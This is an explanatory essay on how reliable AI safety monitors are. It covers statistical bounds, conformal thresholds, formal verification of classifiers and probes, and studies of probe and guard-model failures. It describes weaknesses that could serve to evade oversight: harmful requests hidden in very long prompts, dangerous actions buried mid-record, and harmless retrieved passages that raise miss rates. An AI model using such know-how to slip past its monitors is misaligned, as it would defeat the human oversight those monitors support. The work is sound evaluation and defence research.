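A simpler design may offer the best way forward. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two parts that fails only if both fail. One part is complex and certainly has some faults. The other is so simple that it may have none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, give the resulting limit:

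chance of system failure ≤ chance that the complex part fails × chance that the simple part isn't perfect

If the complex part fails once in 1,000 uses, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simple part has a fault, the chance that both fail on the same use is at most 1 in 100,000. This limit holds because a faulty simple part can at worst fail every time the complex part does. Showing the same figure by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

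No simple program can recognise every harmful message, so this doesn't solve the main problem for monitors. It could help with a narrower job, such as withholding an answer unless the monitor has returned a valid verdict on it.

Designers can also build systems that don't need such reliable software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which makes separate safety mechanisms necessary. Later writers sometimes credited Littlewood and Strigini with a similar fixed limit on demonstrable reliability, but in 2011 the two rejected this, saying that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least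 one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Finding rare language-model failures with fewer samples

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure only once in a million responses. Observing 20 such failures by direct sampling would take about 20 million responses.

Sampling in stages can take much less computation. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a suspicious opening, and one in 1,000 of those ends in the failure. A tester can generate 20,000 openings, find about 20 suspicious ones, and continue each of them 1,000 times. That should produce about 20 failures from 40,000 partial responses. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall probability of one in a million, assuming no other openings lead to the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks down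 a rare probability this way.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) regularly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in failure. They judge that likelihood from the model's internal states, without training another model to generate failures. On safety-related tasks, they report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling. The method depends on a useful warning signal. If dangerous responses look ordinary until the last few words, the tester may follow very few of them and get an estimate that is far too low.

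These methods could help estimate how often a prompted classifier passes a particular harmful message, but they don't predict what messages people will send. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), for example, estimates the probability of failure for a fixed input.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed average miss rate, whichever classifier produced the scores. Suppose an operator collects 999 harmful messages that were not used in training and sets the threshold at their 50th lowest score. The monitor then flags any message that scores at or above it.

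The guarantee requires the next harmful message to be exchangeable with those 999, meaning that every order of the 1,000 messages is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new message is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it is among the lowest 50, so the chance of a miss is 5%.

A classifier that gives random scores would also meet this guarantee by flagging about 95% of all traffic. The 5% miss rate is also an average over the sets of 999 messages the operator might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate would usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

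The guarantee can also fail when the mix of messages changes. Suppose 10% of harmful messages are in Swahili, and the monitor misses 32% of those and 2% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 5%, as guaranteed. If the share in Swahili rises to 40%, the miss rate becomes 14%, although the monitor hasn't changed.

Exchangeability often fails in deployment because the operator collected the 999 messages in the past, and users, languages and file formats change. Messages from the same user also tend to resemble one another. The operator can only collect harmful messages that someone noticed, so the set probably contains too few of the kinds that earlier monitors missed. Frequent recalibration helps with gradual changes, but each round needs new labels.

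Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, urge similar caution about activation probes used to predict when a robot-control model will fail. They set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with undisturbed camera images, and call this a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee. One probe's warnings were active in only 2.63% of the steps in such runs, but because each run has many steps, the probe still started an average of 3.32 warnings per run. An operator who cares about interruptions per run therefore needs a guarantee that covers whole runs rather than individual steps.

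### Choosing the best of many monitors

Developers often train many versions of a monitor, test them all on the same messages and keep the best. Suppose they have 50 candidates, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and test them on 200 harmful messages. Each should miss about 20, but some will miss fewer by chance. If their errors are independent, the best will miss only about 11 on average, for an apparent miss rate of 5.5%. In use, it will still miss 10%. Real candidates often make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

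The rule of three has the same weakness. If 50 candidates each have a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and make independent errors, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass 29,956 tests without a miss. Testers can correct for choosing among 50 candidates by requiring about 69,000 clean tests from each, or they can test only the chosen monitor on a fresh set of 29,956 messages.

The number of candidates isn't always obvious from a published result. Mahato and Ren tested probes on three of the robot model's layers and had no record of a rule for choosing those layers in advance, so they report all three results and don't treat the best layer as an independent choice.

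Rerunning the same tests after a repair causes a similar problem. If a monitor misses 12 test messages and its developers retrain it on those 12, a second run without misses shows that it now handles them, but is much weaker evidence about messages the developers haven't seen. They need new test messages to measure the repaired monitor's miss rate.

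## Which parts of a monitor can be proved correct for every input?

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input, as long as the proof's stated assumptions are true. A test only shows what the program did on the inputs someone tried. If a monitor passes 30,000 tests, we can estimate how it will perform on similar messages, but a proof also covers messages that resemble none of them.

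A small example is the averaging monitor from the first section, whose average should always lie between 0 and 1, even after rounding. Suppose the list has at least one score, every score is between 0 and 1, and the program adds the scores one at a time in double precision. We need to prove that after *k* scores the running total is at most *k*.

- Before the first score, the total is 0, so the claim holds for *k* = 0.
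- If the total after *k* scores is at most *k*, adding a score of at most 1 gives at most *k* + 1. Rounding then picks the nearest number that the format can store. Since *k* + 1 is such a number, rounding can't push the total above it, and the claim also holds after *k* + 1 scores.

After the program adds all *n* scores, the total is at most *n*, so the average is at most 1. The average can't be negative, because the program only adds numbers that are zero or more. Double precision stores whole numbers exactly up to 2⁵³, so the proof covers every list of up to nine quadrillion scores.

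NaN isn't between 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't apply to a list that contains one. The developer has to show separately that an earlier step keeps NaN out.

Several parts of a monitor have properties that a developer can state this exactly:

| Part | A property that a developer could prove for every input | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Every file produces either a complete message or an explicit error | Whether people send files in that format |
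| Rule matching | The program reports a match exactly when the text fits the pattern | Whether the list has the right patterns |
| Score aggregation | The average of valid scores lies between 0 and 1 | Whether averaging hides a short harmful passage |
| Threshold logic | A message passes only if its score is a number at or below the threshold | Whether the threshold suits the traffic |
| Running time | The number of steps is at most a fixed multiple of the text's length, as in linear-time matching | How long a step takes on a busy server |

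The classifier is missing from the table because it has no exact specification.

### A compiler with a proof

Developers usually prove properties of source code, but the processor runs the compiler's output, so a compiler bug can produce a program that lacks the proved properties. The C compiler CompCert is the best-known attempt to remove that risk. According to the CompCert manual, its central theorem is that if the compiler translates a program without reporting an error, the compiled program behaves in one of the ways the original allows, or better if the original would have run into an undefined operation.

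CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, and its developers proved each pass correct separately. To show that a pass handles `a + b` correctly, they assume that it handles `a` and `b` correctly and then deal with the plus sign. This is the same kind of step-by-step argument as the one about averages. The whole proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper. The developers wrote it in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that helps people construct proofs and checks every step.

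The manual estimates that the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. It leaves out some early simplifications of the source code, and the assembler and linker that produce the final file. It also leaves out the preprocessor, which pastes files together before translation starts, because nobody has written a mathematical specification to prove that step against. The wrong translations that Csmith found, described earlier, came from parts the proof doesn't cover.

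The theorem also doesn't cover running time or memory use. A proof that left them out wouldn't have prevented the Cloudflare outage. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. Similarly, a monitor that output "no verdict" for every input would never wrongly pass a message, so its developers would have to prove, or at least test, that it also returns verdicts.

According to its manual, CompCert produces code whose speed is "decent but not outstanding". Programs compiled with it generally run twice as fast as those compiled with GCC without optimisation, and about 10% slower than those compiled at GCC's first optimisation level. On an older CompCert page, which compares it with GCC 4, the slowdown is 15% at the second level and 20% at the third.

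*Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) compares a version of CompCert that has extra optimisations with GCC's second optimisation level on one ARM processor. Programs compiled with CompCert took 10% more processor cycles on average, but individual programs ranged from 23% fewer to 87% more. Programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic do relatively badly because CompCert lacks aggressive loop optimisations. CompCert could therefore compile a monitor's parser and threshold logic with little slowdown, but a neural classifier is a poor candidate because it does almost nothing except matrix arithmetic.

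Whether CompCert slows software down also depends on what compiler a developer would otherwise use, and how. In avionics, developers often switch off almost all optimisations to make a compiler easier to approve, according to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021). For them, a verified compiler can make software faster. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, which calculated a 28% lower processor load with CompCert than with its conventional compiler. AbsInt sells CompCert, so a customer's figure on its website is weak evidence, though it fits the comparison with unoptimised GCC. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler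 towards certification.

Two proofs don't automatically combine into one. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, have proved its C code correct, but they decided against compiling it with CompCert. According to a post in the forum thread *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, the kernel became slower. seL4's proof and CompCert's also use different logics, so the team couldn't be certain that both make the same assumptions about what C code means. The team instead uses a tool to prove that GCC's output for the kernel has the same meaning as the source code.

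### Must verified software be slower?

Tušil argues in *Is software robustness at odds with performance?* that the two need not conflict. His main evidence is Minuska, a tool he built after using an existing one, the K framework. Both tools take a formal description of a programming language and produce an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in that language. Like the certifying algorithms described earlier, K can also produce a certificate for each run, which a separate program checks. Minuska needs no certificates because Tušil proved its interpreter correct once, for every language description and every program.

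The interpreter works much like a rule-based filter. It goes down a list of rules until it finds one that fits the program's current state, then applies it. By the theorem, the interpreter never takes a step that the rules forbid and never stops while they still allow one. For a filter, the corresponding properties would be no false matches and no missed ones.

Tušil found Minuska 10 to 100 times faster than K, depending on which of K's tasks he counted. Tušil and Obdržálek (2024) report in *Minuska* that, for one small calculation of Fibonacci numbers, K took 95.3 seconds to record the run, 4.9 to generate the certificate and 2.8 to check it. Minuska took 0.9 seconds in total, mostly to load the proof assistant.

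The comparison is less favourable to verified software than it looks. K's recording step was slow because the test restarted the tool for every step of the calculation. Without the recording step, Minuska's lead falls from a factor of about 115 to about 9. More importantly, K was producing certificates in every timing, so none of them measures K simply running a program. The timings are good evidence that relying on one general proof can be faster than checking every run, but they don't show that a verified program can match the speed of a well-tuned unverified one. Tušil and Obdržálek themselves call their interpreter "still rather slow".

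Tušil's other example, the programming language Rust, supports a narrower claim that seems right, which is that proving a property of a program can help make it faster. Rust's compiler rules out many errors before the program runs, and can use what it has established to speed the program up. Similarly, a developer who has proved that a score can't be NaN can drop the check for it.

The extra work shifts to development. Minuska's interpreter has about 150 lines of code and its proof about 3,000, and the whole tool took one person four months. A mistake in the assumptions can also make the proof worthless. Tušil and Obdržálek point out that K accepts a language description in which one symbol equals both 3 and 4. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a certificate based on that description would guarantee nothing.

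### A neural network by hand

A neural network is also a program, made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so a developer can prove things about it. The usual question is whether the output stays on one side of a threshold for every input within some range. The network below takes one number, *x*, and has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative (a rule called ReLU):

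*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and a monitor flags any input that scores above 0.6. We want to prove that the monitor never flags an input in this range.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is between 0 and 1. The total 2*x* − 1 is between −3 and 1, so *h*₂ is also between 0 and 1. The score is therefore between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores the connection between the two neurons. A score of 1 would require *h*₁ to be 1 while *h*₂ is 0, but *h*₁ is 1 only when *x* is 1, and then *h*₂ is also 1.

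A linear relaxation keeps some of it by replacing each bent function with a straight line above or below it. Over this range, *h*₁ is never above (*x* + 1)/2, and *h*₂ is never below (2*x* − 1)/4. So

score ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − (2*x* − 1)/4 = 0.75

The *x* cancels out, and the limit falls from 1 to 0.75. If the lower line were flat at zero, the limit would be 1 again, so good verifiers search for the best slopes.

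Branch and bound splits the problem when the limit is still too high. If *x* is between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₁ is exactly *x*, and *h*₂ is never below (2*x* − 1)/2, so the score is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The score stays below 0.6 in both halves, which proves the claim. The limit of 0.5 is exact, since the score is 0.5 at *x* = 0.5.

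Splitting can double the number of cases for every neuron whose total can be either positive or negative, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually by ruling out whole groups at once, but no known method is fast on every network.

An incomplete method may return "unknown" even when the property holds, as interval bounds did here. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete method proves the property or finds a counterexample. Either kind can be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

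Randomised smoothing treats the network as a closed box and so avoids the problem of size. It adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each input number, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the majority verdict. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies get that verdict, and *p* is above one half, no change to the input shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. The monitor can only estimate *p*. If 1,000 copies all agree, the rule of three gives *p* ≥ 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the safe distance is 2.75σ. With 10,000 copies it is 3.43σ, so ten times as much computation extends it by only a quarter. A thousand runs might be affordable for an activation probe but hardly for a prompted classifier. The guarantee also belongs to the noisy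 majority vote, which may be less accurate than the original classifier.

### Errors in the verifiers

Since 2020 researchers have compared neural-network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, whose results the organisers presented in July. That round had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a tool should guess only if its answer is more than 93.75% likely to be correct.

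α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear relaxations with branch and bound, came first. Second was vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third.

The penalty exists because verifiers have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the wrong answers, including missing counterexamples, from the previous round. SobolBox had 55, NeuralSAT 5 and CORA 2. NeuralSAT and CORA aim to give real proofs, but SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, so its higher total is no surprise. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

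Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the organisers rely on counterexamples. If one tool claims a proof and another produces an input that breaks the property, they accept the counterexample. One set of problems doesn't need this check, because the answers are known from the way the problems were built. It encodes 100 logical formulas as small networks, half of which can produce a certain output and half of which can't.

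Floating-point rounding can make even counterexamples unreliable. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, while the network runs on rounded numbers. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they recounted the results and accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17. Some of the proofs counted as wrong may have been correct for the original property, because the tolerance made the property easier to break.

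Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the stated limits exactly. If the network's output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the official run of the network also uses rounded arithmetic. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the verifier.

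### How far can the activations of a linear probe move?

A linear probe is simple enough to need no verifier. Suppose that for activations *x*, its total before the logistic function, *w* · *x* + *b*, exceeds the threshold by *m*. If the activations change by δ, the total changes by *w* · δ, and the size of that change is at most the length of *w* times the length of δ. The verdict can't flip unless this product reaches *m*. So no change works if it is shorter than

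*m* / |*w*|

where |*w*| is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), which have a length of 5, and the total exceeds the threshold by 2. The safe distance is then 2/5 = 0.4. It can't be any larger, because a change of (−0.24, −0.32) has a length of exactly 0.4 and lowers the total by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, which brings it down to the threshold.

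This is useful against numerical noise. Two servers may round differently and produce slightly different activations for the same message. If an engineer can show that the difference is never longer than 0.01, both servers will give the same verdict on every message whose total is more than 0.05 from the threshold. The engineer could use a slower check for the few messages that are closer to the threshold.

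The guarantee doesn't carry over to texts, because a short edit can move the activations a long way. If only one token's activations changed, they would have to move by 4,000 to shift the average of a probe that averages over 10,000 tokens by 0.4. But a language model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start can move the activations of thousands of later tokens together.

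Distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Suppose that deleting "not" from "do not hurt him" moves the average activations by 1, while a complete rewording with the same meaning moves them by 6. A safe distance of 0.4 covers neither edit. Any distance large enough to cover the rewording would also guarantee the same verdict after the deletion, when the verdict ought to change.

Without a formal definition of "harmful", engineers can prove only that nearby inputs get the same verdict as the original, even if that verdict is wrong. If the probe misses a harmful message by a wide margin, the same calculation proves that it will also miss nearby harmful messages.

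VNN-COMP includes safeNLP, a set of problems meant to bring verification closer to language. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its creators took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated rewordings of each. A language model turned every version into 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a small network gives the right label to every point in the smallest box that contains all the versions of one sentence. The creators of safeNLP suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems.

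The box is better than a fixed distance because its shape comes from real rewordings. But it can exclude new rewordings and include sentences with a different meaning. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, which is where an unfamiliar spelling or language would cause errors.

Developers can prove some properties of a whole monitor without knowing how its classifier works. Suppose the monitor first converts all text to one standard Unicode form. Two messages that differ only in how they encode "ü" then become identical, so a deterministic classifier must give them the same verdict. This one-line proof holds for every text, provided the conversion is correct and no later part of the monitor uses the original version.

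## How well do AI safety monitors hold up on inputs unlike their test data?

No mathematical proof guarantees how a monitor's classifier will behave on unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In a study of Gemini probes published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe trained on short prompts missed 9.98% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 87.88% of similar requests buried in very long prompts.

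An appendix lists 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turn into attacks. To set thresholds, the researchers used only short attack requests and short harmless prompts unrelated to programming, but the short harmless prompts in the test set were all about programming.

The test set also contained prompts of around 900,000 tokens, which the researchers built by surrounding a short request with the code of whole software projects. They measured nine error rates and combined them using the weights given earlier (50 for false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions). Two of the nine concern deliberate evasion. The table shows the other seven for some of the classifiers, in per cent:

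| Kind of input | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | Rolling-window probe | Maximum probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 82.14 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.41 | 10.07 | 7.04 | 6.71 | 6.04 | 14.09 | 25.50 |
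| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | 8.20 | 3.28 | 4.92 | 11.48 | 9.84 | 19.67 | 14.75 |
| **Misses** | | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 9.98 | 9.40 | 8.58 | 9.51 | 8.58 | 11.37 |
| Long attacks | 99.13 | 87.88 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 0.0 | 6.06 | 55.41 |
| Attacks in conversations | 63.32 | 35.91 | 29.34 | 26.25 | 20.85 | 13.51 | 27.41 |

The seven classifiers score within about five points of one another on short attacks, but on long attacks the best misses none and the worst misses almost all. A developer who tested only short prompts would not have seen this difference.

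### How a long prompt hides a short request

The averaging probe is the simple design from the first section. Suppose it scores each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request at 10 and every other token at 0. The average is 50 · 10 / 1,000 = 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and about 0.0006 in a prompt of 900,000. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the request only in the short prompt. Lowering the threshold to 0.0005 would catch it in both, but then a single mildly suspicious word, scoring 1 in a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens, would also set off the monitor.

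An attention probe uses a weighted average, so that some tokens count for more than others:

*f* = (*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

Here *v* is a token's score and *a* is its weight, and the probe computes both from the token's activations. Suppose the probe has learned to give harmful tokens 100 times the weight of ordinary ones. The result is then 8.4 for the 1,000-token prompt, far above the threshold, but only 0.055 for the 900,000-token prompt, because there are so many ordinary tokens that their total weight exceeds that of the harmful ones.

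Training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward a larger ratio, since 8.4 is already a clear flag. With a ratio of a million, the long prompt would score 9.8. Training on long prompts may have led the probe to learn a much larger ratio, and it cut the miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory and the team had to keep moving data in and out.

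In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raises no false alarms on ordinary long prompts but has a very high miss rate. This contradicts their statement that the probe flags too much on long prompts.

The size of the improvement from long training is also uncertain. Every other miss rate on long attacks in the study matches a whole number of misses out of 231 prompts; 87.88%, for example, would be 203 misses. The 1.34% rate doesn't, but it does match 23 misses out of 1,718, the number of long attacks the paper lists before the removal of those whose requests also appeared in the short training data. A different member of the team evaluated this probe, so it may have had an easier test that included requests it had already seen. Long training almost certainly helped a great deal, but the 1.34% miss rate could be too low.

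### Taking the highest score instead

A probe that takes the maximum token score ignores the prompt's length. In the invented example, that score is 10 in both prompts, so the monitor flags both. The maximum probe in the table adds up the highest score from each of 20 sets of scoring weights, called heads, and it missed none of the long attacks.

The monitor also flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. Longer prompts tend to have higher maximum token scores because each extra token is another chance of an unusually high score. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The researchers had set the threshold on short prompts, so it was probably much too low for long ones. A separate threshold for long prompts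 might have removed many of the false alarms, but the monitor would then have missed some harmful prompts.

The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 10 among nine zeros would give a window average of only 1, while a harmful passage of 50 tokens that each score 10 would give an average of 10. Although trained only on short inputs, the probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of ordinary long prompts. Using the maximum over single tokens instead, with the same trained probe, reduced misses to 1.73% but raised false alarms to 1.85%.

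This robustness may come with slightly lower accuracy on familiar data. In a second experiment, the team tested the designs on ordinary classification tasks, such as recognising political news, with training and test data from the same source. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The median was 0.983 for the ordinary attention probe and 0.979 for the rolling-window version, so a developer choosing by that result would pick the ordinary probe, which fails on long prompts.

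An automated search of about 2,500 designs produced a probe that missed 4.76% of long attacks. The search received some long prompts as feedback, so they weren't entirely new to that design. Like the rolling-window probe, it did much worse on conversations, where harm can build up over several messages, missing 32.05% of attacks.

### Are language models inherently more robust?

Kramár and colleagues describe large language models as "inherently more robust to distribution shifts due to their generality". Results for two of the three models they tested support this for long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. But the smaller Flash-Lite, also a general language model, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, so generality alone isn't enough to make a model robust to longer prompts.

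The evidence from conversations supports the claim somewhat better. Flash missed 13.51% of the attacks in conversations, about half the rolling-window probe's rate, but it raised more false alarms on harmless conversations about cybersecurity. On long attacks, the probe missed 3.03% and Flash missed 6.06%, but the probe's advantage is less certain than the percentages make it seem, because they represent only 7 and 14 misses out of 231 prompts.

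More recent models also have trouble with long inputs. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* tested whether language models notice when a coding agent does something dangerous. Records of an agent's work often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier benchmarks for this task rarely went beyond 100,000. The models tested, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, missed dangerous actions more often in longer records. Even obvious attacks became much harder to detect in the middle of a long record, and none of the three monitors in that comparison caught them all. According to a post about the paper, letting the models reason for longer usually helped.

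Flash may have done well in the Gemini study partly because of where the harmful request appeared in the long prompts. It was at the start, at the end or just before the last software project, never deep in the middle. Noticing one action among thousands of similar ones in an agent's record is also harder than spotting a request for an attack among unrelated code.

The Gemini paper overstates the case for probes as well. Its latest version still claims that the rolling-window probe, using the maximum over tokens, outperforms all the language models. In the results table, that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The claim may be left over from an earlier draft that gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, two other probes have the lowest errors, at 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The rolling-window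 probe is just behind Pro, at 0.95%.

The weighted errors are hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine printed rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 3.6% for the probe, so the researchers must have combined the rates in a way their formula doesn't show. Flash has the lower error either way, but the error rates for each kind of input are a better guide than the weighted figure.

### Rounding errors that change a verdict

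A probe's input can change slightly even when the text stays the same. Servers usually process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can change the result because of rounding. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes on activations from one configuration each and tested them on the others. The probes judged the sentiment of film reviews or recognised spam text messages. The study used three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three number formats: float32, the most precise, and the shorter bfloat16 and float16.

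For probes that read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts (about one in 1,300) changed between two runs. In float32, with only the batch size varied, no verdicts changed in 201,960 comparisons, which also included probes that read generated text.

Probes that read the model's own output were much less stable, because rounding can change what the model writes. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference decides between them, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 left 25% of the texts with a different word or word piece at one or more of the checked positions by the twentieth token. Khatri compared the probes' verdicts at that point:

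| Text in the two runs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same at every position checked | 0.15% |
| Different | 12.9% |
| All texts | 2.76% |

In these tasks the correct label is that of the original review or message, so whenever two verdicts differ, one is wrong. That wouldn't always be true for a monitor of a chatbot's answers, because if one run produces a harmful answer and the other a harmless one, the monitor should give different verdicts.

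These changes barely affected accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy differed by an average of 0.31 percentage points between two runs, although the share of verdicts that changed was nine times as large. For example, if a monitor reads the same 1,000 messages twice, and 15 correct verdicts become wrong while 12 wrong ones become correct, its accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points even though 27 verdicts changed.

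Khatri recommends comparing the verdicts from different runs example by example. Differences between runs matter to a user who wants to know why the monitor blocked a message it let through the day before, or to an engineer trying to reproduce a fault. Accuracy also has to be measured, since a monitor can repeat the same mistakes in every run.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can store. Every activation that Khatri recorded from the layers halfway through the model, three-quarters of the way through and at the end was NaN. A probe on any of those layers would have let every message through unless its code checked for NaN, as explained earlier. Khatri left this configuration out of the results.

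The low rate at the prompt may not carry over to harder tasks. Recognising spam is easy, and most messages score far from the threshold. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they must separate harder cases at a low false alarm rate. The batches of 4 to 16 requests were also small for a busy service. For probes that read generated text, Khatri suggests rerunning the finished text through the model in a fixed configuration, or using software that gives the same result whatever the batch size.

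### A new model under an old probe

Developers also replace the monitored model, which changes the activations far more than rounding does. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

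In the first nine comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and how the model received the prompt, so the study doesn't show which difference made the second group more stable. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update shifts them all by the same amount. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, with the threshold set so that 1% lie above it. If an update raises every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will be above the threshold.

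This affects how developers should check a probe after an update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) judged probes by criteria based on AUROC and found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) often made its probes unreliable. When Shire and Kim applied those criteria to their 18 comparisons, none counted as a failure. Across many layers in the first group, a rule based on two of the criteria caught only 1.9% of the cases where the false alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the false alarm rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others.

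The developer can fix this by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until 1% of them are above it. In the first nine comparisons, this returned the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. The fix works only as well as the stored prompts represent current traffic. It also does not measure the miss rate, which requires labelled harmful prompts.

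### Harmless documents and misleading formats

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The paper covers three versions of Llama Guard, which was trained for this task, and two general models instructed to do it.

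In a metamorphic test of the kind described earlier, the study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests from public test sets. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, with a range from 3% to 24% across monitors. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. It changed 24% of its verdicts, 90% of them for the worse, which raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points.

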